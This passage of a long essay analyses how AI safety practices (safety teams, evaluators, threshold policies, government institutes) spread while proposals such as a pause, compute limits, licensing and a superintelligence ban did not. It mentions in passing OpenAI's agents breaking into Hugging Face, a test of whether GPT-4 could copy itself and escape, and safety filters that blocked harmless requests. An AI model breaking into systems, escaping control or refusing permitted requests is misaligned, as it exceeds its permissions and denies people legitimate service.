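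Byline Times presented all this as a conflict of interest, and some of it may have been. The government had promised that appointments would follow its normal rules on conflicts, but did not tell Byline Times what that meant in practice. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. Selling was expensive, because the company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026.

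The connections lead to Google and DeepMind as well as to Open Philanthropy, so they are poor evidence that one funder was in charge. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also heard directly from the companies at the Downing Street meeting in May 2023. Demis Hassabis briefed him separately that year on whether AI was an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) records that Sunak later sought clearance to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. The job shows how close British politics and the AI companies have become, but it came nearly two years after he founded the institute, so it cannot explain why he founded it.

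AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit critical of the field, argued in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that effective altruism and longtermism (the view that people should give great weight to the long-term future) receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. If so, donors create a pattern by favouring some ideas over others, without anybody designing it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

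In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

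Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, after leaving his post, on a podcast he co-hosts. Another speaker had just said he had heard second-hand that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company (Fortune, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

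Anthropic does openly try to influence regulation, but the claim about startups is the weak part of Sacks's charge. California's SB 53, the most important state law at the time, puts its main duties on large developers such as Anthropic and exempts nearly every startup from them. Levine had similarly argued in 2023 that rules for the most advanced models would burden the companies that build them and help smaller ones. Venkatasubramanian disagreed, saying that any limits on who can work on "risky" AI would favour today's leading companies. He has a point about licences, which anyone who wanted to build an advanced model would need, but his argument is much less convincing when applied to a law that exempts small companies.

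Even if Sacks were right, he would have identified the deliberate strategy of only one company. Anthropic's competitors have often opposed the laws it is accused of using for regulatory capture, and it did not create the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind or Britain's institute. Sacks and the critics of 2023 were looking at many of the same people but described different plans, since the critics thought a philanthropic funder was in control and Sacks thought Anthropic was.

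### Habryka's account of a choice in 2023

Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that hosts much of the field's online discussion, made a more detailed case for planning in February 2026, after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. In his account, the field had to decide in about 2023 how to deal with governments and AI companies. One side, which included him, wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and to ask for rules that would slow it immediately, such as limits on the computing power used in training. The other side thought policymakers were not ready for this and first wanted commitments from companies to slow down if their models reached a dangerous capability.

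Habryka estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding moved to work on the second plan, in which organizations such as METR and Apollo would develop the tests and people inside companies and governments would work on the commitments. He called this the single decision that most affected where people in the field worked. He had assessed both METR and Apollo for grants and talked to many people who were considering joining them, so he was in a good position to know why people joined.

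Karnofsky disagreed, replying that interest in evaluations came before the idea of conditional commitments, that it had always attracted more resources, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. However, ARC Evals' 2022 hiring notice already described measurements as a basis for developers' commitments, which counts against his first point. Another participant objected that Habryka had overlooked a lot of technical research, such as Redwood's.

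The 60% estimate is also hard to reconcile with Habryka's own numbers. He thought that almost half of the field's safety talent worked at Anthropic. He first said that most safety work there revolved around its Responsible Scaling Policy, but reduced this to 15 or 20% of the work at Anthropic after Karnofsky objected. On those figures, Anthropic would contribute at most a tenth of the field's talent to the plan, and nearly everyone elsewhere would have had to work on it for the total to reach 60%. The estimate is more plausible if it excludes the companies, as one of his remarks suggests he intended.

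The participants also argued about how much METR had drawn on the existing field. One named 14 people at METR who had been involved in AI safety for years, including four who had worked for funders. A METR staff member answered that only two or three employees had previously worked full-time on technical safety. Both could be right, since the longer list included grantmakers, policy staff and people who had been students. METR's staff knew the field and its funders well, which would help ideas spread whether or not anyone was directing them.

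Habryka called the shift a decision, but he did not say who made it, and he wrote that different people went different ways. He mostly described many people choosing jobs and grants after hearing the same arguments. The exception is the small group around ARC Evals, which wrote down its plan, got advice from Karnofsky while he was helping to run the largest funder, and worked directly with Anthropic and OpenAI. This is the strongest evidence anyone has found that the field's use of evaluators and threshold policies was planned.

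### What experts wanted at the time

If the field had agreed on a strategy in 2023, its experts should have been able to describe it. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024, a period that includes the months when Habryka thought the choice was made. He asked them how AI might cause a catastrophe, what the field should do about it, and what mistakes the field had made.

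Their answers varied widely. Six said the most promising research was interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, while two others were sceptical of it. Four chose testing models from the outside, which is most of what METR and Apollo do. Seven stressed regulation, and two said they were not enthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow AI down in some way, and three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had helped create all three.

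These numbers are minimums, because McLean didn't raise every subject with every person. He chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which exaggerates the disagreement. But he could not get an interview with anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), and leaving out its staff, who held some of the most pessimistic views, understates it. Still, people carrying out an agreed plan would be unlikely to give such mixed answers.

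But a few leaders can steer a field whose members disagree, as long as the members follow them in practice. Four of McLean's interviewees complained that too many people adopted the views of a small elite, and one of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring." The interviews are good evidence that the field had no agreed strategy, but weaker evidence that it had no influential circle.

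### Classifying the four practices

The table gives the closest of Mintzberg and Waters's types for each practice, first where it began and then as it spread.

| Practice | Most deliberate part | Type at first | Type as it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Founders of DeepMind and OpenAI wanted safety research, and Open Philanthropy paid to encourage it at OpenAI | Unconnected | Consensus, with shared beliefs that make it partly ideological |
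| Evaluation organizations | ARC Evals planned its own tests and hoped that other groups would join in | Unconnected | Consensus |
| Capability-threshold policies | ARC Evals and Karnofsky designed the policy, promoted it and hoped that regulators would follow | Umbrella | Consensus, then partly imposed by the Seoul deadline |
| Government safety institutes | Sunak created Britain's institute, and Britain and its partners later promoted the model | Entrepreneurial, within Britain | Consensus |

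Threshold policies are the most deliberate of the four. ARC Evals set out what a policy should cover and left each company to fill in the details, as the leader of an umbrella strategy would. Unlike such a leader, it could not give the companies orders. Evaluation organizations are the next most deliberate, since Barnes wanted more of them, though she did little to create them.

The last column is less informative than it looks. Consensus is the type that best fits a leaderless field, so almost anything that spreads through such a field will be classified as consensus. If one group had quietly steered the others through friendship and grants, the result would look much the same.

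### Does "planned locally, emergent across the field" explain anything?

"Planned locally, emergent across the field" would describe almost any activity in which organizations make plans and nobody is in charge of them all, so it is too broad to be a useful summary of the table. It fits the twelve climate initiatives that Mintzberg, Etzion and Mantere studied, and would fit the restaurants of a large city. To explain anything about AI safety, the phrase has to rule out a rival explanation, and the obvious one is that a connected group steered the field.

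Some evidence favours the view that the strategy was planned. Barnes's plan covered more than one practice, combining tests with a standard for companies and eventual enforcement by governments. The practices also tend to have more substance in organizations close to the network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote more rigorous threshold policies than most later adopters, and Britain's institute, which had Christiano among its early advisers, does far more testing than most of its imitators. One would expect this if a small group supplied the substance and everyone else copied the outline. However, these organizations are also among the richest in the field, and money alone might explain the difference.

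The results are much harder to reconcile with a group steering the field. Barnes wanted governments to make the standard compulsory, but most founded institutes with no power to compel anyone. METR still tests unreleased models only when companies let it. People close to the funder promoted licensing without success. Open Philanthropy took a seat on OpenAI's board to improve the company's approach to safety, and less than four years later many of OpenAI's safety researchers left to start a competitor. A group in control of the field would probably have got more of what it wanted.

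A narrower claim fits this evidence better. A connected group designed the first threshold policy and the early evaluations, and had a plan that linked them. The practices then spread and changed mostly for reasons the group did not control, such as summit deadlines, commercial pressure and governments' concern for their standing. This claim would be wrong if an internal memo from 2021 or 2022 named evaluators, threshold policies and state testing bodies together, and the funder's grants then followed it. Such a memo, if it exists, could still become public, as OpenAI's early emails did through Musk's lawsuit.

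## Proposals that were not adopted

People in and around the AI safety field have proposed a pause in training, a legal limit on computing power, licences for advanced models, and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safer rival in some circumstances. None of these measures has taken effect, so studying only the four practices that spread could lead someone to overestimate how often the field gets what it asks for.

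| Proposal | Who would have had to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause in training | All the leading developers, or their governments | Rejected in 2023 |
| Legal limit on training compute | Governments of countries with leading developers, then others | Never tried |
| Licence to train or release advanced models | A national legislature | Rejected so far in the United States |
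| OpenAI's promise to stop competing | OpenAI | Adopted on paper, never used |
| Ban on superintelligence, or a treaty against it | Congress for an American ban; at least the United States and China for a treaty | Still live |

### The six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included every important developer, and for governments to impose one if the companies could not arrange it quickly.

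The open letter's request was narrower than many people thought. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that it did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. A month before the letter, OpenAI had written that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit growth in the computing power used for new models, and the signers replied, "That point is now."

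More than 1,100 people signed the letter at the start, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fortune (2023) reported that day that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. In April Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and in May he told senators it had no plans to start within six months.

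By Altman's account, OpenAI was already doing roughly what the pause letter asked, for its own reasons. Nobody outside the company could check this, and its competitors made no such claim. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk had incorporated xAI in the same month that he signed the letter. The companies continued developing their models, and no government imposed a pause.

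### Limits on computing power

A legal limit on training compute would make a pause easier to enforce. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could find most of the places where it happens. They could also estimate the number of computing operations in a training run. For a standard language model, this is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of words or word fragments in its training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion word fragments would need about 6 × 10^25 operations.

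In the same week as the 2023 pause letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in Time magazine a worldwide ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI system. He wanted governments to lower the ceiling over time and to be willing to bomb data centres that violated it. Oliver Habryka also favoured limits on compute in that year's strategy debate. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, well below most estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.

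Yudkowsky wanted to keep lowering the limit on training compute because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could stay under a fixed limit and still build a model that would once have needed eight times as much compute. A falling limit would eventually restrict ordinary research, and governments would have to police many more people.

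Governments have used compute thresholds to trigger reporting and testing requirements, not to limit how large a model developers can train. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and the European Union use similar thresholds to decide which developers must publish safety frameworks or test their models.

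The United States has legally restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, limiting China's access to computing power. The aim was to stay ahead of a rival, however, and the restrictions do not limit how much computing power American developers can use.

Senator Bernie Sanders came closer to a domestic limit in March 2026 with the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). It would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The bill cites the 2023 pause letter, but also deals with jobs, privacy and civil rights. It would slow the growth of computing power without limiting any particular training run, since a company could devote more of its existing data centres to one model. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

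No legislature has voted on a limit for individual training runs. Decision-makers have therefore given few reasons for refusing one, and its supporters have no trial results to cite.

### A licence for advanced models

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards. His example of a standard was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape. ARC Evals had just run such a test on GPT-4.

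Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter, also told the senators he wanted an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a bipartisan framework for legislation, but Congress did not enact it.

Licensing advanced AI models would have required Congress to define "advanced", give an agency the power to refuse licences, and pay for enough experts to make those decisions well. Opponents worried that the leading companies would find it easiest to get a licence. Sam Altman, who had earlier supported licensing, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

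In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

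The accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September was also voluntary. Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, called it a framework for self-regulation. At the event, Vice-President J. D. Vance explained that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

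A company that depends on federal contracts and goodwill might treat a White House request for voluntary review as an order. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described how Anthropic's April disclosure of Mythos's hacking ability had pushed the administration into the role of "industry gatekeeper." Unlike a licensing agency, however, the White House does not have to publish its standards or apply them equally, and a company has no decision to appeal.

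A government can require permission in advance, as China does. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before offering many generative AI services to the public. Officials have mainly used the system to control political content, so it provides little evidence of how well a licence would prevent a catastrophe.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

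In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race that left no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

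The promise in OpenAI's charter to help a rival that is close to AGI leaves all the important judgements to OpenAI. Its leaders would have to decide that a rival was ahead, close to AGI and trustworthy, and then persuade investors and staff to help it win. The charter does not name anyone outside the company who could make them do this, or define AGI precisely enough for an outsider to show that the promise applied.

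OpenAI has never announced that it was using this clause of its charter. It came closest to joining a safety-minded rival in November 2023, when board members discussed a merger with Anthropic after dismissing Altman. The talks did not lead to a merger, and there is no public evidence that the board was acting on the charter.

The clause has nevertheless been useful to OpenAI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI listed it among the features of its structure that gave the company good incentives. The clause also survived when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new corporation must publish the charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the corporation will use to carry out its mission. The agreement does not specify what would trigger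 the clause or how the state would enforce it.

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI but did not mention the promise. Altman expected that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Working with a rival is a much smaller concession than giving up the race to it. Altman also committed to being open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not explain why he left out the promise.

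The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had campaigned against the restructuring, asked the company to confirm that it still held to the promise and to describe how it had prepared to keep it. The group suggested that OpenAI do this in its upcoming first annual report on its mission. A credible answer would need to cover at least who decides whether a rival qualifies and what help OpenAI would give.

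### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized a second statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that developers could do so safely. The signers included Prince Harry and the businessman Richard Branson. Fortune (2025) reported that in the organizers' own poll, 73% of Americans wanted robust regulation of advanced AI.

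Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill, which they announced on 3 September 2026. According to a summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would:

- forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and have a new cabinet-level agency supervise the destruction of any that exists;
- pause advanced AI development until the agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models;
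- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and dissolution for companies, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty";
- make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, backed by export controls.

The bill would therefore bring back the pause and something close to licensing along with the ban. Its definition of superintelligence covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Depending on how a court interpreted "broad range," that might include models already on sale. A separate part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what most supporters of a ban fear.

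The sponsors based their case partly on companies' threshold policies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and presented the bill as a way to make them keep those promises. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise in February, so the sponsors were trying to restore by law a commitment the company had dropped. The announcement also cited OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face.

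*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) described the level of support for the bill as unclear. The bill had not become law by early December, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it by the end of the current session in January 2027.

AI companies have not endorsed a ban, but during 2026 they moved towards shared limits. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the American government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The employees, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, did not say that anyone should slow down yet.

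In September, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers could keep building smarter AI under such limits. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the thresholds could rise as safety methods improved.

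OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If the model gives the words of a passage the probabilities p1, p2, and so on up to pN, its perplexity is (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N). A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. This measure avoids the main weakness of a limit on compute, because the score would still reflect gains from more efficient training. But perplexity could miss gains from trial-and-error training, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text.

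Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty. They argued that rules had to be shared because OpenAI's recent pause had come "at a real competitive cost."

A worldwide limit would depend mainly on the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said that AI should always remain under human control. Neither government has announced a limit on what its companies may build. The talks make a treaty more plausible than in 2023, when no such channel existed, but negotiators would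 still have to agree on what to limit and how to inspect each other's data centres.

### Was a pause politically possible?

Holden Karnofsky argued in February 2026 that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he and others had hoped. This had undermined some of his original hopes for threshold policies, but he thought it was an even stronger argument against an immediate pause. He had seen almost no interest among policymakers in limiting the size of training runs, and their main concern was whether a safety measure would hold back the industry.

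He also thought that a company that paused alone to raise the alarm would look deluded, and that some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. He believed a company near the front of a race was in a better position to propose that everyone stop.

Habryka replied that political support was about what he had expected in 2023, or slightly better. He had never thought a short pause would achieve much by itself, and saw its main value as making later pauses easier, when models were more dangerous. He and many others had wanted to make the case for slowing down to policymakers, but in his view most of the field's resources went into evaluations and conditional commitments instead. Another critic argued that political will has to be built, and that Anthropic's leaders had weakened it by publicly dismissing a pause.

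The claim about resources is partly right. Open Philanthropy paid for fellows and think tanks in Washington, and the pause campaign had nothing comparable there. But the Future of Life Institute, one of the campaign's main backers, had money available. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, according to Politico. The institute did not spend most of that on campaigning for a pause, so the gift does not show what a large campaign could do.

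Licensing is a better test of Karnofsky's view. It had support from well-funded think tanks, the head of the best-known AI company and senators from both parties, but Congress did not adopt it. A mandatory pause would have restricted companies more, so it would probably have failed in 2023 even with the same support.

Supporters of a pause can point to strong public concern about the pace of AI. The table gives the share of Americans who told pollsters in 2026 that it was moving too fast.

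| Pollster | When | Too fast | Too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) | February | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov (2026) | May | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | Published in October | 64% | 8% |

In a later YouGov poll, at the end of May, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly.

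These figures do not show that demand grew during the year, since the pollsters asked different questions and the first and last results are almost the same. A majority already preferred to slow AI down in July 2023, when 72% of American voters said so in a YouGov poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Someone can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting a ban, or without caring enough to change their vote.

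The larger change was among politicians and AI companies, and most of it came after Karnofsky wrote. His account of political appetite therefore describes 2023 to 2025 better than late 2026. It has not been disproved, because the American measures adopted since then are voluntary. Supporters of a pause now have a bill, a large majority in the polls and some agreement from the companies they want to restrain, but no government has yet ordered those companies to stop.

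## What separates the practices that took hold from the proposals that did not

Public support is a poor predictor of which AI safety measures companies and governments adopt. Polls since 2023 have found that most American voters want AI to slow down, but no government has ordered a pause. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which few voters have probably heard of. Research on how new practices and policies spread offers better predictors.

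### Three theories of adoption

The sociologist Everett Rogers spent his career reviewing studies of how people take up new practices, beginning with Iowa farmers and hybrid corn. TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations* summarizes his conclusion that a practice spreads faster when it looks better than what it replaces, suits the adopters' values and needs, is easy to understand and use, can be tried on a small scale, and has results that others can see. Its spread depends on how adopters, rather than experts, judge these five features. In the studies Rogers tabulated, the features explained between 49% and 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. But most of those studies dealt with American farmers, and most measured the features only after the innovation had spread.

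AI safety measures are preventive, adopted now to avoid a harm that might come later. Rogers (2002) argued in *Diffusion of preventive innovations* that such innovations spread slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. When the harm is a catastrophe, the reward is also invisible, since nobody can see a catastrophe that was prevented. The safety measures that spread usually gave the adopter another benefit sooner. Human feedback made chatbots more useful, for example, and a safety institute got a government into discussions about models built in other countries.

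In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments take up some ideas and ignore others. In his account, recognition of a problem, proposed solutions, and the political mood develop more or less separately. Occasionally they come together in a brief "policy window," which a crisis may open. Successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand," as Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes him, because politicians often move on before anyone can design a workable solution.

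A proposal that gets discussed may still not be adopted. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes how later researchers split Kingdon's window into two stages, one in which advocates get a proposal onto the agenda and another in which it has to survive party bargaining and vetoes. Licensing got through the first stage in 2023 and failed at the second. Signé also reports a finding by Schiff (2024) that public attention to AI on social media influenced what Congress discussed when that attention concerned the economy, but not when it concerned ethics. Fear of catastrophe does not clearly fit either category, but the finding gives reason not to assume that politicians will act on whatever worries the public.

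Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction* (2006), a study of the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy, gives four reasons why one government's choice affects another's. Under coercion, a powerful actor changes the incentives of weaker ones. Under competition, governments copy a policy for fear of losing investment or exports to a rival that has it. Under learning, they adopt a policy after seeing evidence that it worked elsewhere. Under emulation, they copy others without much evidence of success. E-International Relations' *Diffusion Across International Organizations* adds that emulating similar organizations may bring legitimacy and resources.

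Of the four explanations, learning fits AI safety worst. It predicts that companies will adopt policies after those policies have measurably succeeded, but when most companies published their threshold policies in February 2025, nobody had shown that the earlier ones reduced risk. Competition better explains what happened to the policies afterwards. Simmons and colleagues describe how strict regulation can last while every rival keeps it, then give way once one of them drops it. By early 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all made their most demanding promises depend on what competitors did.

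### Nine cases and five features

Rogers and Kingdon together suggest comparing the practices and proposals on five features. The first is whether one adopter is enough, so that a company's leaders or a government's ministers can act without anyone else's consent. Rogers noted that American towns added fluoride to their water sooner when a mayor or city manager decided than when voters did. The other four are whether the measure requires little of the adopter at first, whether there is a text to copy or a working example, whether someone inside the adopting company or government champions it, and whether its supporters have it ready when public attention peaks, as it did in 2023 and again in the autumn of 2026.

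The table's answers for the four practices describe the time when each began to spread beyond its first adopter. The answers for the five proposals describe the most favourable moment for each up to December 2026.

| Case | One adopter is enough | Cheap at first | Text or example | Champion inside | On offer at a peak of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopted** | | | | | |
| Safety teams | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
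| Evaluation organizations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capability-threshold policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government safety institutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Not adopted** | | | | | |
| Six-month pause | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Limit on training compute | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Licence for advanced models | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's promise to stop competing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
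| Ban on superintelligence | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers are debatable. For evaluation organizations, the adopter is the developer that gives testers access, and the champions are people like the Google DeepMind and Anthropic researchers who called for such testing in May 2023. The pause letter counts as having no usable text because it called for a verifiable pause without specifying how to verify it. A draft treaty to limit compute has existed since 2025. OpenAI's promise counts as not adopted because no other company copied it and OpenAI never used it.

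The practices that took hold differed most clearly from the proposals that did not in needing only one adopter and few resources at first. All four practices met both conditions, as did one of the five proposals. Having an inside champion distinguishes the two groups less well, since licensing and the ban both had supporters in Congress. A usable text and good timing hardly distinguish them at all, because four of the proposals had a usable text and four had good timing. The pause letter, for example, was well timed, coming out two weeks after GPT-4.

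Five yes-or-no features allow 32 combinations, and these nine cases cover only five. In particular, the answer on cost matches the answer on the number of adopters in every case. Either feature might explain the pattern without the other having any effect, and no statistical method could separate their effects using these nine cases.

OpenAI's promise matches safety teams on all five features, so those features cannot be enough to make a practice take hold. One difference is that a safety team has daily work, some of which improves the product, while the promise gave nobody anything to do until a rival came close to building AGI.

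### Cases that fit badly

Two cases outside the table help to separate the effect of how much a proposal demands from the effect of how many adopters it needs. The Seoul commitments were meant for many companies at once, but signing required little of them, and twenty companies signed. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was still gaining signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline for publishing a framework. The international network of safety institutes was also a collective effort that required little of its members, and it has lasted.

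Expensive measures that one company could take alone have a mixed record. OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Anthropic withdrew its promise of security against hostile states but kept its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, those safeguards required Anthropic to run extra filters on its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partners that also serve its models to run the same filters. Anthropic had publicly committed to the standard and put an executive in charge of it before most of this work arrived, which probably made the standard harder to give up.

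Judging from these few cases, needing little to get started matters more to adoption than being able to act alone. This conclusion is tentative, and a different selection of cases might reverse it.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was expensive from the first day, because the company had already paid to build the model. OpenAI could act alone and had its own test results to justify the decision. But this was one company's decision, not a practice that others adopted, and OpenAI had just released other models. It shows that a company will sometimes accept a large expense, but it doesn't explain much about what makes an expensive practice spread.

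The features do not easily explain why some companies signed at Seoul and then published nothing. Each could have written a framework alone and at little expense. They had existing frameworks to copy, and METR even offers an example for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, signatories had also agreed to put sufficient resources into their internal accountability. The companies that published nothing may have had nobody inside pushing for a framework, and they certainly faced no penalty for not publishing one.

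In Rogers's work on incentives, paying people to adopt a practice produced more adopters, but they had less reason to continue with it, and the practice might bring less benefit. Pressure from the Seoul deadline may have had a similar effect, which would fit the lower scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks published afterward.

### Forgotten failures

A researcher who studies only successful practices will attribute their success to features that many failed ones shared. Rogers said his own field, the study of how innovations spread, made this mistake because organizations that promoted innovations often paid for the research, and failed innovations left few traces to study. He recommended comparing a failure with a success in the same community, and collecting data while a practice was still spreading.

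The table follows the first piece of advice, but its five failures are all famous, and a proposal usually becomes famous by asking for something dramatic. Less famous failures may look more like the successes. DeepMind's ethics board needed only Google's agreement, took few resources to set up and had the founders' support, yet it achieved almost nothing. ARC Evals once thought it might certify models, but certification never became a large part of its work. If there are dozens of forgotten ideas like these, needing few resources and only one adopter is common among failures too, and the table overstates the importance of both features.

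The best remedy would be a list of proposals compiled before anyone knew which would be adopted. McLean's interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024 would be a good start. A researcher could score every measure the experts recommended on the five features, without looking up what happened to it, and then check which ones were adopted.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Simmons and colleagues start by assuming that each government decides independently, then look for evidence strong enough to reject that assumption. A sceptic can start with the same assumption about AI safety. Customers want reliable products, so companies have commercial reasons to test their models and study how they work. Governments already test medicines and aircraft, and after ChatGPT they might well have tested AI even if nobody had spent years worrying about superintelligence.

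This objection is weakest for threshold policies. Companies responding separately to ChatGPT would probably not have published their policies so many months apart, or with such specific details in common.

The objection is more serious for government institutes. The company executives who alarmed Sunak in May 2023 might have alarmed him regardless of what safety researchers were writing. Cabinet papers would be good evidence if they showed which options officials considered that summer and who suggested them.

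DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic might not have existed, or might have started later, if their founders had not worried about AI. Anyone who credits the AI safety field with these companies' safety teams therefore has to consider whether it also brought forward the race that made the teams necessary.

Even if a practice would have been adopted eventually, adopting it two years earlier could be valuable in a field moving this quickly. Speeding up adoption is a smaller achievement than creating the practice, but it is easier to show that someone did it.

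### Features chosen with the answers in view

Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, observed that Kingdon's concepts are popular because they can apply in most contexts, and that this is also their weakness. In hindsight, almost any success looks like a good idea that came at the right time. The five features in the table have the same problem, because they were chosen after the outcomes were known.

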